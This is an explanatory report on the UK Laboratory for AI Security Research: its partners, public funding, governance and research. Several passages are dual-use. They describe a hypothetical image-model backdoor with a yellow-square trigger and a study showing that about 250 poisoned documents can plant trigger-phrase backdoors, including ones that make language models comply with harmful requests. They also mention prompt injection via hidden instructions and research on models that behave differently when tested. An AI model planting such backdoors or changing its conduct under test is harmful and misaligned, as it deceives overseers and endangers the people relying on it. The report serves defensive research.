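# The UK Laboratory for AI Security Research: how the partnership is organised and what each partner does

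## What the laboratory is, who belongs to it and who pays

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a British public-private partnership that studies the security of artificial intelligence. Its members are government departments and agencies, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and Plexal, a London innovation company. The government announced the laboratory in November 2024 and paid for its launch. LASR is unrelated to LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs), a training programme.

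AI security means protecting AI models, the data behind them and the computers they run on from attack. LASR's remit is wider. Its *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* gives the aim as countering threats "to and from AI", which covers both criminals who use AI to write malware and those who tamper with other people's models.

Tampering can be hard to spot. Suppose a company wants a camera system that recognises vehicles at the gate of a power station. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so its engineers download and adapt a pre-trained one, which someone else has trained on a large collection of pictures. But an attacker has added pictures to that collection of lorries with a small yellow square on the bonnet, all labelled "ambulance", and the model has learned to link the square with ambulances. The engineers test it on ordinary pictures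 and it does well. When a lorry with a yellow square drives up, the model classes it as an ambulance and the gate opens. This hidden rule is called a backdoor. Testers rarely find one by chance, because they don't know what trigger to look for, and the rule is stored in millions of numbers, not in a line of code they could read. It can also survive when the engineers adapt the model. LASR has run a competition on the security of AI supply chains for this kind of reason. Its *Advancing knowledge. Driving growth. Securing the future of AI* says that pre-trained models "can introduce hidden risks".

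The example also suggests why a government would want agencies, universities and firms to work on the problem together. The company knows which model it downloaded and what the model controls. Academics are better placed to work out how to detect backdoors in general. An intelligence agency may know who is planting them but may be unable to publish how it knows. Plexal's *LASR work commences* argues more loosely that the scale of AI calls for "a synchronised approach between government, academia and private industry". The partners also want to turn research into products that British companies can sell.

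### The launch

Pat McFadden announced the laboratory on 25 November 2024 in a speech to allied officials at the NATO Cyber Defence Conference at Lancaster House in London (*Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech*). He was then a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of the government. He said the laboratory's job would be "to assess the impact of AI on our national security". Most of the speech was about Russia. AI was the first of three areas where he wanted stronger defences, and his one example of a state already using it for cyber attacks was North Korea, which the United States had publicly accused of using AI to develop malware faster and to look for security gaps.

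The Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office also issued a joint press release promising collaboration with like-minded countries, starting with NATO allies and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) (Markson, 2024, *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*).

The laboratory was still at an early stage in December 2024. An MP asked that month whether it would be operational in time to inform the Strategic Defence Review, the government's review of defence policy. The Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty (2024) did not say yes or no, but replied in *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, a pair of written answers of 11 December, that the programme to deliver the laboratory had "only just started its work".

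### The partners

Five departments and agencies make up the government side:

- The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) is the foreign ministry, and leads the programme within government.
- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the ministry in charge of AI policy at the time of the launch.
- GCHQ is the signals intelligence agency.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, is the national technical authority on cyber security.
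- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's science organisation.

Four organisations carry out the work. Plexal calls them "delivery partners", as does Horton (2024), in *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*, who gives each one's task:

- The University of Oxford trains doctoral students in AI security and investigates AI supply chains.
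- The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, studies weaknesses in AI models and ways to detect interference with them.
- Queen's University Belfast takes part through its Centre for Secure Information Technologies, where companies and academics develop AI security technology together.
- Plexal brings in companies and helps them take products to market.

The published membership lists differ slightly on which government bodies belong. The fullest list has ten names, and ADS's *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference* (2024), Markson and Plexal all gave it on launch day. All three probably drew on the government's press release, so their agreement adds little evidence that the list is right. It includes the nine partners above and the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, which the government renamed the AI Security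 Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* lists eight names, leaving out Dstl and the institute. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* names two departments and then refers to "intelligence agencies".

| Government body | Launch list (ADS, Markson, Plexal) | University of Oxford | The Alan Turing Institute | LASR's own site |
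|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCDO | Named | Named | Named | "HM Government" |
| DSIT | Named | Named | Named | "HM Government" |
| GCHQ | Named | Named | "Intelligence agencies" | "HM Government" |
| NCSC | Named | Named | Probably under "intelligence agencies" | "HM Government" |
| Dstl | Named | Absent | Not named | "HM Government" |
| AI Safety Institute | Named | Absent | Not named | "HM Government" |

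All of them include the four delivery partners.

The differences between these lists are weak evidence that the membership changed. Oxford published its list soon after the launch, when the laboratory was "newly announced", so two members had little time to leave. Oxford may have named only the bodies it deals with, the formal arrangements may have covered fewer bodies than the press release did, or someone may have shortened a long list. The Turing's list begins with the word "including", so a body missing from it could still be a member. "HM Government" on the laboratory's site could cover all six bodies or only some of them.

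There is slightly more evidence about the AI Security Institute. The science minister Lord Vallance (2025), in *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, told Parliament about the institute's "collaboration with" LASR and the NCSC. The phrase suggests that the institute is separate from LASR, but it would also make the NCSC separate, and the NCSC is on both of the lists that name individual agencies. Similarly, in a February 2025 statement on the UK Parliament website, the government promised that the institute would work with Dstl and with LASR, as if Dstl were not a launch partner. Ministers evidently did not choose these words to settle who was a member. The safest description of the institute is a launch partner that ministers have since described as a collaborator. Dstl can still be described as a launch partner, because nothing published later contradicts the launch list.

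DSIT's entry is now out of date because the government began breaking up the department in July 2026 and handing its functions to others. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the AI Security Institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office but did not mention LASR, so it is unclear which department will take DSIT's place in the partnership.

### What kind of body it is

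McFadden said in his speech that he was launching a laboratory "at the University of Oxford". Plexal reproduced those words, but the laboratory's own news item, LASR (2024), replaces them with an ellipsis when quoting the same passage.

The laboratory has several sites, and no published account identifies one of them as its headquarters. McFadden's reference to an institute in Oxford looks like a simplification, not a plan that later changed. The ADS notice, which seems to follow the press release closely, already described a partnership on launch day and listed Oxford as one of ten partners. Oxford did claim "a lead role", and David De Roure, its academic director for LASR, looked forward to "a collaborative research centre in Oxford". Plexal announced a dedicated space in London for work with industry, and Queen's planned a workshop for AI and cyber security at its existing centre. The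 venue for LASR's first programme for small companies, which LASR (2024) advertised as LASR Validate, was Plexal's premises in Stratford, east London.

LASR also does not seem to have legal personality, meaning the capacity to own property, employ people and sign contracts in its own name. Doughty gives the most exact description on record, calling it "an FCDO-led ISF programme". The ISF is the Integrated Security Fund, a government fund for national security, and a programme in this sense is a budget with a set of objectives and someone in charge. In their descriptions of LASR, none of the partners calls it a company, a charity or a statutory body. Only a check of the company and charity registers could rule out a legal entity behind the name, but the fund would not need one. The fund's annual report (Integrated Security Fund, 2025) lists the ways its programmes pay for work: a commercial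 contract, a grant agreement, a memorandum of understanding, or delivery by a department's own staff. Each of these arrangements can be made directly between a department and a university or a firm.

If that is right, saying that LASR "funded" a research post or "agreed" a partnership is shorthand, because one of its members holds the money and signs the agreements.

### The public money

The government has announced two sums for LASR. The first, announced at the launch, was £8.22 million from the Integrated Security Fund. McFadden's figure of £8.2 million and the £8 million in some press reports are the same sum, rounded. ADS called it an "initial" round, and the government hoped it would attract investment from companies. No account of the launch gives the period the money was meant to cover.

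The second came six months later, when McFadden (2025), in *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, a speech in Manchester on 7 May, committed "an extra £7million to LASR's research over the next financial year". By then, he said, the laboratory had funded ten doctoral students at Oxford, a team of nine researchers at the Turing and work at eight other universities. He did not say which fund the money would come from. The British government's financial year starts in April, so in May 2025 the "next" one was strictly 2026–27, but he may well have meant the year that had just begun. The fund allocated its money one year at a time, so if the £7 million was for 2026–27, ministers had announced nothing specific for 2025–26.

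Together the two announcements come to £15.22 million. That is a total of promises, since the government has not published what LASR actually spent.

The Integrated Security Fund exists to give departments money for national security work beyond their core budgets. It replaced an older fund for conflict and stability overseas on 1 April 2024|UK Integrated Security Fund

The fund also took over domestic work such as the National Cyber Programme. In 2024–25 it spent £965 million across more than 20 departments and agencies. Departments bid for the money, Cabinet Office officials sift the bids, ministers on the National Security Council agree provisional allocations, and the Prime Minister approves them.

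The Cabinet Office answers to Parliament for the fund, and a Deputy National Security Adviser is the official in charge of it. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Minister for Development and Africa* (2026) quotes a ministerial letter of June 2026 that confirms both points and adds that the Security Minister and the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister set the fund's direction. The FCDO accounted for 81% of the fund's spending in 2024–25, so LASR, an FCDO-led programme with Cabinet Office money, followed the fund's normal arrangement.

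Its accounts don't show LASR's share, and neither do two ministerial statements on its allocations. The annual report breaks spending down by theme and by department, and LASR would presumably fall under "Cyber and Tech", which cost £124.57 million in 2024–25. The Security Minister, Dan Jarvis (2025), put that theme's allocation for 2025–26 at £99 million, in a table that leaves out activity exempt from publication. If the £7 million came from that year's allocation, it was about 7% of the total. Jarvis (2026) gave allocations of £118.5 million for 2026–27, £107.5 million for 2027–28 and £100.5 million for 2028–29, with a fifth of the allocations in the last two years held back in case priorities change.

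The government does not appear to have published any figure for LASR since May 2025. Some public support continued after that, as Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* lists "HM Government" and the technology company Cisco as sponsors of a later competition for small firms. A much larger funding package in October 2026 does not seem to include money for the laboratory by name. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reported £130 million for AI cyber defence. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which add up to the same amount. That leaves none of the £130 million for a separate LASR budget, though the laboratory's partners could still receive money through either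 scheme.

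## What the government partners do and who decides

The partners have published much more about the work of the universities and Plexal than about the government's. When Plexal described the laboratory's first joint event, in December 2024, it gave each of the four delivery partners a task but mentioned the government side only collectively. LASR's website also covers all of "HM Government" in one sentence, which says it works with companies to turn research into "dual-use tools, techniques and capabilities" (those with both civilian and military uses). The best guide to a single department's role is often its ordinary job, but a role inferred from that is a guess.

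### The five departments and agencies

The FCDO's documented role in LASR is to lead the programme. Doughty told MPs that it would bring government, academia and industry together to "share information" and would "inform many aspects of government's work", but he did not say what FCDO officials do day to day. They may handle the collaboration with NATO and Five Eyes countries that the government promised at the launch, since foreign ministries normally deal with allies. The Foreign Secretary is also the minister responsible for GCHQ, which could explain why a foreign ministry leads an AI research programme.

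DSIT ran policy on AI and, from 2023, on cyber security. In 2025, the Prime Minister also made it responsible for the cyber security of the government and the public sector (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). The closest thing to a description of DSIT's work in LASR is an answer Lord Vallance, then a DSIT minister, gave in January 2025, when a peer asked what LASR could offer the public and private sectors. He said DSIT was "working closely with partners" to understand the threat AI poses to national security and was using that knowledge to shape policy, but he did not say that the knowledge came from LASR.

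DSIT would have been well placed to use LASR's research in rules for AI security. According to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government has published a code of practice that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, and has worked with ETSI, a European standards body, on a global standard that builds on the code. A finding about backdoors in pre-trained models, for example, would help anyone revising either document. It is unclear whether LASR's research has contributed to them.

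The new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT in July 2026 and moved only its AI work to the Cabinet Office. Cyber policy went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and science to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), according to The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026).

LASR could fit under any of the three, because it pays for university research that involves both AI and cyber security. Ministers' titles don't show which one it belongs to. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, is addressed to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at both the Cabinet Office and DBIST, but it does not mention LASR. The cyber minister, Liz Lloyd, also has posts in two departments, DCMS and DBIST.

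Six days after that letter, MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported that the government had not yet settled where a few of DSIT's policy areas would go, but expected to do so by the end of the month. It also reported that DBIST would keep some AI policy, including growth and innovation, which are among LASR's aims. The changes may have little practical effect on the laboratory, since the FCDO led it and DSIT was a partner.

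GCHQ gathers intelligence from communications and helps protect the UK's own communications. Plexal's *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential of AI* (2025) calls GCHQ "a key strategic partner of LASR". GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, joined a discussion that LASR hosted in San Francisco during the RSA Conference, a large cyber security event. One conclusion was that companies need to hear sooner what national security bodies require. GCHQ is presumably a source of such requirements, though Plexal does not say so.

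GCHQ has a reason to take part beyond its knowledge of attackers, because it may depend on AI itself. The launch announcement, as ADS reproduced it, said that AI could help intelligence agencies collect and analyse material. An agency that uses a model to sort intercepted messages needs to know that nobody has trained the model to overlook some of them.

The NCSC advises organisations on cyber security and helps to manage the worst attacks. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) said that the centre had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, over twice as many as the year before. The NCSC's clearest documented role in LASR is in the collaboration with Cisco. McFadden said in May 2025 that Cisco would work with GCHQ, the NCSC and other partners to expand the laboratory's research capacity, and Plexal's description of the arrangement also names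 both agencies. Neither McFadden nor Plexal explains what NCSC staff would do. Staff could tell researchers which attacks happen in practice, or use the results in the advice that the NCSC gives to companies.

No published source describes what Dstl does in LASR. Plexal included it in the launch-day list without giving it a task, and Plexal's later overview, *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security*, omits it. Defence is one of LASR's stated purposes, and Dstl would be well placed to test whether a technique works on military equipment, but its role might equally be limited to attending meetings.

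### Who leads the programme

The Cabinet Office is not on any of the membership lists, but it has been at least as visible as the FCDO, through McFadden's announcements and its responsibility for the fund that financed the launch. Most likely, the Cabinet Office sponsored LASR and the FCDO managed it.

The best evidence that the FCDO leads is Doughty's phrase "an FCDO-led ISF programme". A lead department normally manages the budget and paperwork. The phrase does not identify the official in charge or show whether GCHQ, for instance, could block a project the FCDO wanted.

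Other facts that seem to bear on the question are weaker:

- **The joint press release.** This suggests that the Cabinet Office and the FCDO both had a stake in LASR and agreed on the wording. Departments often share an announcement when a policy involves more than one of them, whoever runs it afterwards.
- **The parliamentary answers.** MPs address a written question to a department, which can pass it on if the subject belongs elsewhere. The FCDO kept the one it received about LASR in December 2024, so it accepted some responsibility. But members of the House of Lords put their questions to the government as a whole, and the government gave a question about LASR to DSIT that same month. Answering for a programme in Parliament is therefore not the same as running it.
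- **Cisco's work with GCHQ and the NCSC.** This shows which agencies were to work with the company. Technical staff can work closely with a company on a programme that another department controls, and McFadden did not say who had approved the agreement.

The FCDO's position may also have changed. In a statement to Parliament, Starmer (2026) announced that management of the Integrated Security Fund had moved permanently from the FCDO to the Cabinet Office on 1 April 2026. The Fund had already reported, however, that a Cabinet Office unit managed it in 2024–25. Perhaps the money had gone through the FCDO's accounts until the move, since Starmer said that "associated funding" was moving too. Doughty's description of LASR is from 2024, and ministers do not appear to have said since the move whether the FCDO still leads LASR.

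### How it approves projects

The rules of the Integrated Security Fund give some idea of how the main agreements were made. Each programme has a business case, which sets out how the programme will pay the organisations that do the work. The programme follows government procurement rules and any procedures of the department that runs it. That department checks the commercial decisions, and ministers approve them where necessary. If LASR followed these rules, the FCDO should hold a business case for it, and FCDO officials probably checked the agreements with the delivery partners.

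Smaller decisions are harder to trace. A department might approve a grant to a university without choosing the doctoral students' topics, and the Turing commissions some research from other universities. LASR refers to "defined objectives" and "agreed safeguards" for its partnerships, but does not publish them or say who agrees them.

The partners do not appear to have published the name of a chair, a list of board members or a contract notice for the laboratory. Nor have they named a senior responsible owner, the official personally accountable for a government programme. The fund as a whole has one, but that job covers hundreds of millions of pounds of other work. The chief executive and other officers shown on LASR's website are placeholders left over from a website template, and the text under one of them refers to someone with a different first name.

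The closest thing to a contract is an undated £46,200 award listed on Stotles, a site that collects public tenders. It paid for Plexal to support the Cabinet Office on a short project with DSIT and the Ministry of Defence's AI centre, to plan and pilot "a new AI co-creation capability". This could have been groundwork for LASR, since it involves Plexal and two or three of the same parts of government. But the notice doesn't mention LASR, GCHQ or any university, and its description would fit plenty of other projects.

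A grant record, an audit report or a reply to a freedom of information request could show who signed the agreements and what they required. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to GCHQ, so a request to the FCDO or one of the universities would have a better chance, although the Act exempts information about GCHQ that other public bodies hold.

### How LASR relates to the AI Security Institute

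Lord Vallance told Parliament that AISI's collaboration with LASR and the NCSC aimed to understand "the interplay of cybersecurity and AI security", with coordination "where there are shared objectives". This suggests they run their own programmes and consult each other on some subjects. He did not suggest that either AISI or LASR was in charge of the other.

Roughly speaking, AISI studies the harm a powerful model could do to people, while LASR studies attacks on the models themselves. In a February 2025 statement on the UK Parliament website, the government gave AISI a leading role in testing AI models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one such test, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI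 could complete it much faster. It also studies whether models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. The engineers at the power station would need LASR's research rather than this work to find out whether someone had tampered with their camera system.

The work of LASR and AISI overlaps. LASR's remit includes threats from AI, and Plexal explained at the start that the Turing's part of the programme covers safeguards against malicious use of models. AISI also works on protections, together with AI developers and the NCSC, according to Parallel Parliament. So a method for stopping a chatbot from helping to write malware could come from either body. Plexal calls both "technical convenors" that can direct research money towards practical problems.

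AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, are another likely overlap. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work with the NCSC and AISI on how to respond to incidents involving agents. If an agent deletes a company's files because it misunderstood an instruction, the incident is closer to AISI's field. If it deletes them because an attacker hid an instruction in a document it was reading, the incident is an AI security problem in LASR's sense. Responders may not know at first which has happened.

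AISI is also connected to GCHQ, one of LASR's partners, through its interim director, Adam Beaumont, who was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen AISI's links with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont's official biography, *Interim Director*, says that he led "a cutting-edge AI research lab" and fostered public-private partnerships. It does not name the lab, so it is not evidence that he or GCHQ ran LASR, although the description sounds like LASR.

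Ministers have recently given AISI more attention. In 2025 McFadden promised LASR more money at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference. A year later Jarvis spoke there about AISI's tests of Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and did not mention LASR. One speech is weak evidence of a change in priorities. The reorganisation may matter more, because the Cabinet Office now houses AISI and manages the fund that launched LASR. That could make it easier to coordinate the two or merge some of their work, but the government does not appear to have announced plans for either.

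## What Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and Queen's University Belfast do

All three academic partners were working on AI security before the government launched LASR. Their descriptions of the laboratory mix existing research with new plans, so it is often hard to tell which projects LASR has paid for.

### The University of Oxford

Five Oxford departments support LASR's doctoral students: computer science, engineering science, mathematics, physics and statistics. De Roure, the academic director, is a professor at the Oxford e-Research Centre. The university described the ten students as "an initial cohort" who would do fundamental and applied research, but it does not appear to have published their topics. The mix of departments would suit a problem like the camera system at the power station, where a mathematician might try to prove that a model has no backdoor while an engineer tries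 to plant one.

The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2024) reported Oxford's role on 5 December, two months into the academic year. By May 2025, ministers had said that LASR had funded ten PhDs. They may have meant students who had already started, or places for October 2025. A British doctorate usually takes three or four years, so few of the ten are likely to finish before 2028.

The word "initial" suggests that Oxford expected more students later, but neither Oxford nor LASR appears to have announced a second cohort. LASR's website listed no doctoral openings in March 2026. Two months later, its home page still had dummy Latin text under headings for doctoral places at Oxford, the Turing and Queen's, so someone evidently planned to advertise places at all three. The lack of listings is weak evidence that recruitment has stopped, because universities also recruit through their own admissions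 pages.

Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) does the university's research on AI supply chains. Its director, Sadie Creese, said at the launch that the centre would also study how ready countries are to secure AI. According to GCSCC's *AI Supply Chain*, the centre has three projects on supply chains. One, with Plexal, led to a report in March 2026.

Another project is about bills of materials, or lists of components, for AI. If the power station's engineers had one for their camera model, they could see which set of pictures the developers had used. If someone later discovered that the set was poisoned, the engineers would know at once that they had a problem. But the list would not help them discover the yellow squares.

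The centre's researchers interviewed people from the main initiatives to develop such lists. They found, preliminarily, that the initiatives are uncoordinated but heading in similar directions, and that two large gaps remain. There is no adequate global database of AI vulnerabilities to check a list against, and it is hard to prove that every component matches its entry in the list. The researchers call bills of materials "necessary but not sufficient".

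The third project models how damage spreads when many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. GCSCC describes the modelling as still in development.

GCSCC also held a conference on AI and cyber security in Oxford from 29 September to 1 October 2025. Its sessions covered differences between countries' policies, inequalities in the AI supply chain, cybercrime and the future of global AI security. Participants suggested very general next steps, such as "bridge silos" and "break with binary thinking". Side events presented individual LASR projects, but LASR's *GCSCC hosts AI Cybersecurity Conference in Oxford* (2025) does not name them.

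### The Alan Turing Institute

The Turing does some of its LASR research with its own staff, including the nine researchers McFadden counted in May 2025, and commissions the rest from universities. LASR describes the commissioned work as "programmes of curated research in academia", in the UK and "close allied nations". The institute's LASR research is part of its Defence and National Security Grand Challenge, which it runs in close collaboration with the government.

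The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), a call for proposals on AI security, gives the most detailed account of how the institute commissions such research. It came out three months before LASR's launch and does not mention the laboratory.

The institute accepted applications only from UK universities and research institutes. It wanted a theorist to lead each project and required the researchers to already have jobs at the university. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024) gives an opening date of 21 August and a deadline of 2 September, which left 12 days to apply. This short window would have favoured groups with staff and ideas ready.

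Each project could receive between £50,000 and £200,000, excluding VAT. The institute paid the full economic cost, which includes salaries and overheads such as buildings. Projects were to last three to six months and finish by 31 March 2025. Applicants could propose an extension of up to a year, but the institute did not promise to fund it.

The call had five research areas, with dozens of questions between them. For example:

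- Model security: can someone detect tampering from a model's behaviour alone?
- Data security: can statistical tests identify data that came from an AI model?
- Learning security: how can developers stop attackers from reconstructing private training data from a model's parameters?
- AI and cyber security: do changes in a model's files show whether someone has adapted it for a new task or planted a backdoor?
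- Evaluations and safeguards: do the results of a safety test still hold after someone modifies the model?

The institute preferred mathematical analysis to experiments and encouraged researchers to report "dead-ends", which academics usually leave out. It also said that technical research on defending against cyber attacks by AI would not be a priority in the first year, because much of it was speculative and could be sensitive.

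A panel scored the proposals on five equally weighted criteria: quality, viability, significance, expertise and use of resources. Proposals also needed a minimum score for significance. The institute planned to announce the results on 16 September. Six-month projects had to start by 1 October, and a team that had not signed its agreement ten working days before then could lose its place to one on the reserve list. Taken literally, this deadline gave the winners of six-month projects one day to sign, which may be why the institute made universities accept its terms when they applied.

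Those terms required researchers to get the institute's approval before publishing, though it promised not to withhold approval unreasonably. The work was unclassified and did not require security clearance, but researchers might have to pass a basic background check. They also had to attend regular meetings with a "technical partner" from one of the programme's partner organisations, sometimes at a government site. These meetings probably allowed government specialists to follow the projects closely.

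Who owned the results is less clear. The institute put its terms in a separate "Research Service Agreement", which applicants had to request by email. The agreement's name, the VAT and the list of deliverables, which included a final report and any source code, suggest that the institute was buying a service rather than awarding a grant. Buyers of research often acquire rights to the results, but universities often negotiate to keep those rights, so the agreement could have given ownership to either party.

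### The eight universities

In May 2025, McFadden mentioned LASR research at eight universities. *Cyber sector is target for growth as Government supports businesses*, a UK Government press release issued the same day, lists Queen's and Lancaster among them. The Turing's call probably paid for at least some of the research, although no published document appears to confirm this.

The dates fit, because the projects had to finish five weeks before the announcement. The subjects fit too, because the call covers everything Plexal listed as the Turing's part of LASR. The institute described the call as part of a "wider multi-year programme in AI security" with government agencies. That programme could have become the Turing's share of LASR, since Doughty told MPs that government departments had developed the concept for the laboratory together, and that work must have started before the launch.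 The cost is also plausible, since eight projects would have come to between £400,000 and £1.6 million of LASR's initial £8.22 million.

If the call was the source, ministers were crediting LASR with projects that the Turing had chosen before the laboratory was public. But the Turing or another partner could also have commissioned the eight universities separately after the launch.

Lancaster illustrates the difficulty, because it had several connections to government work on AI security. Lancaster University's *Security of Artificial Intelligence* records a project on AI vulnerabilities that Simona Soare led from November 2023 to February 2024. The Turing's call cites a 2024 literature review by "S. Soare", presumably the same person, so the institute probably knew Lancaster's work. Lancaster academics also reviewed the whole field of AI security research at DSIT's invitation, according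 to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*. None of this shows which Lancaster project ministers had in mind, but a list of the winning proposals probably would.

### Queen's University Belfast

Much of the work that Queen's Centre for Secure Information Technologies (CSIT) planned for LASR concerns security products that use AI. Using AI for security is different from securing AI, but the two overlap when attackers try to fool such a product.

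The centre's main facility for this work is its Cyber-AI hub, which is older than LASR. Queen's began the hub's programme in 2023 and is due to finish it in 2027, according to DSIT's *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub* (2026). The programme also includes doctoral training and bursaries for master's students. In November 2023, a year before LASR's launch, DSIT hired consultants to evaluate it. Queen's planned its LASR workshop as an addition to the hub, so the hub's students and research should not be credited to LASR unless a source makes the connection.

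When LASR started work, Paul Miller, CSIT's deputy director, gave two examples of research. He described both as current and did not say that LASR would fund them.

One was on malware detectors that resist deliberate evasion. Such a detector learns from examples of harmful and harmless programs, then scores each new file. Suppose it blocks anything above 0.5, and a program that steals passwords scores 0.9. If the attacker pads the program with code copied from a calculator, it still steals passwords but looks more like ordinary software, so it scores 0.4 and gets through. Researchers can make this harder by training the detector on padded malware too, or by making it rely on features that an attacker can't change without breaking the program. Miller called this work crucial for the internet of things, meaning everyday devices with network connections.

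The other was on formal verification of the AI in autonomous vehicles. Verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves correctly across a range of situations, whereas testing covers only the situations that someone tries. For example, engineers could test a road-sign model on a thousand slightly lighter and darker pictures of a stop sign, but it might still misread the next one. A verification program can calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each part of the model could produce if every pixel changed by up to 2%. If "stop" scores higher than every other answer even in the worst case, no change of that size can make the model misread the sign. In symbols, f(x′) = f(x) for every picture x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most the permitted change ε, where f(x) is the model's answer.

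The proof applies only to that picture and to changes of that size. A sticker changes a few pixels by much more than 2%, so a proof like this would not rule out a backdoor such as the yellow square. Miller also referred to "systems of AI models", which are harder to verify because a vehicle may pass one model's output to another, and engineers then have to prove how the models behave together.

### Published research

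The figures ministers gave in May 2025 cover the people and universities LASR had funded, not their findings. In March 2026, LASR's website listed three research themes (supply chains, AI agents and infrastructure) but no papers. The doctoral students had had little time to publish by then, and sensitive findings may go only to the government. LASR may also have funded papers that it has not listed, because academics usually publish in journals or at conferences and name their funders in a note at the end.

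Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) does acknowledge LASR's support. The researchers wanted to establish what an AI supply chain consists of and where it can fail. They held a workshop with people from government, industry and start-ups, and surveyed 18 participants from 13 organisations beforehand. They then divided the supply chain into five layers:

1. hardware, such as chips and servers
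2. computing infrastructure, whether rented or owned
3. the "AI core", meaning the data, the algorithms and the model
4. deployment, the systems that put a model into use and keep it running
5. integration and user interfaces, which connect it to people and other software

The poisoned pictures in the power station example would belong to the third layer, while the engineers might deal only with the last two. The report also describes real attacks. In 2022, attackers uploaded a fake component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI, to a public software library and stole data from people who used the fake component.

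Of the 18 survey respondents, 14 (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and five (28%) reported changing suppliers because of problems with trust or compliance. At least one organisation had more than one respondent, so its experience may count more than once, and people who attend a workshop on AI supply chains are unlikely to be typical. The survey is reasonable evidence that the problem exists in several industries, but not of how common it is.

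The Turing has contributed to a stronger scientific result, though that result's connection to LASR is uncertain. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much training data an attacker must control to plant a backdoor in a language model. Earlier researchers had assumed a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

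The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up just 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The number of documents mattered much more than the percentage, so poisoning a larger model would take an attacker little extra work.

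The team found a similar pattern when it poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. But the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage survives the safety training that companies give a model before release. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

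Six of the 13 authors worked at the Turing, and the others were at AISI, Anthropic, Oxford and ETH Zurich, with some holding two posts. Ed Chapman of the Turing and Xander Davies of AISI ran the experiments that led to the main hypothesis. The Turing had been interested in the question since at least 2024, when it issued a call asking for evidence on how much data an attacker would need to control. The authors thank "His Majesty's Government" for its support without mentioning LASR. This could refer to LASR's funding for the Turing or to support from AISI, which is also part of the government.

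## How Plexal brings in companies and how far they have invested

According to Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research*, the government called its funding model for LASR "catalytic", meaning that its launch money was intended to attract "further investment and collaboration" from industry. The government does not appear to have published how much investment it wanted from companies, or by when.

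Nor did it define "investment", which could mean a company paying for research at a university, sponsoring a competition, lending its staff or letting researchers use its tools for free. It could also mean an investor buying shares in a start-up that LASR had helped. If a venture capital fund put £2 million into such a start-up, the money would help the British AI security industry, but none of it would pay for LASR's research, and the fund might have invested anyway. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether to count the £2 million as private investment that LASR attracted.

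### Plexal's job

In *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security*, Plexal describes itself as LASR's "front door for industry". It looks for organisations with AI security problems and for small companies that might solve them, then tries to bring the two together.

Plexal asked companies what made it hard to adopt AI and where they had seen AI systems fail. It planned to publish the answers in an "Opportunity Book" for start-ups and academics. By early 2025, according to Plexal's *Understanding company risk appetites, rise of the Chief AI Officer*, LASR had a "problem book" of as many as 50 challenges. This was probably the same project. Some of the challenges were academic questions, and others were about ethics or law.

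Plexal also runs the LASR Hub, a shared office at its Stratford premises. People who work on AI and security can use it for free, with up to three passes for each organisation that is new to Plexal. Plexal promises not to take shares in the companies or profit from their intellectual property. There is also an online community and a series of panel evenings, which began in London in January 2025 and then moved to Manchester.

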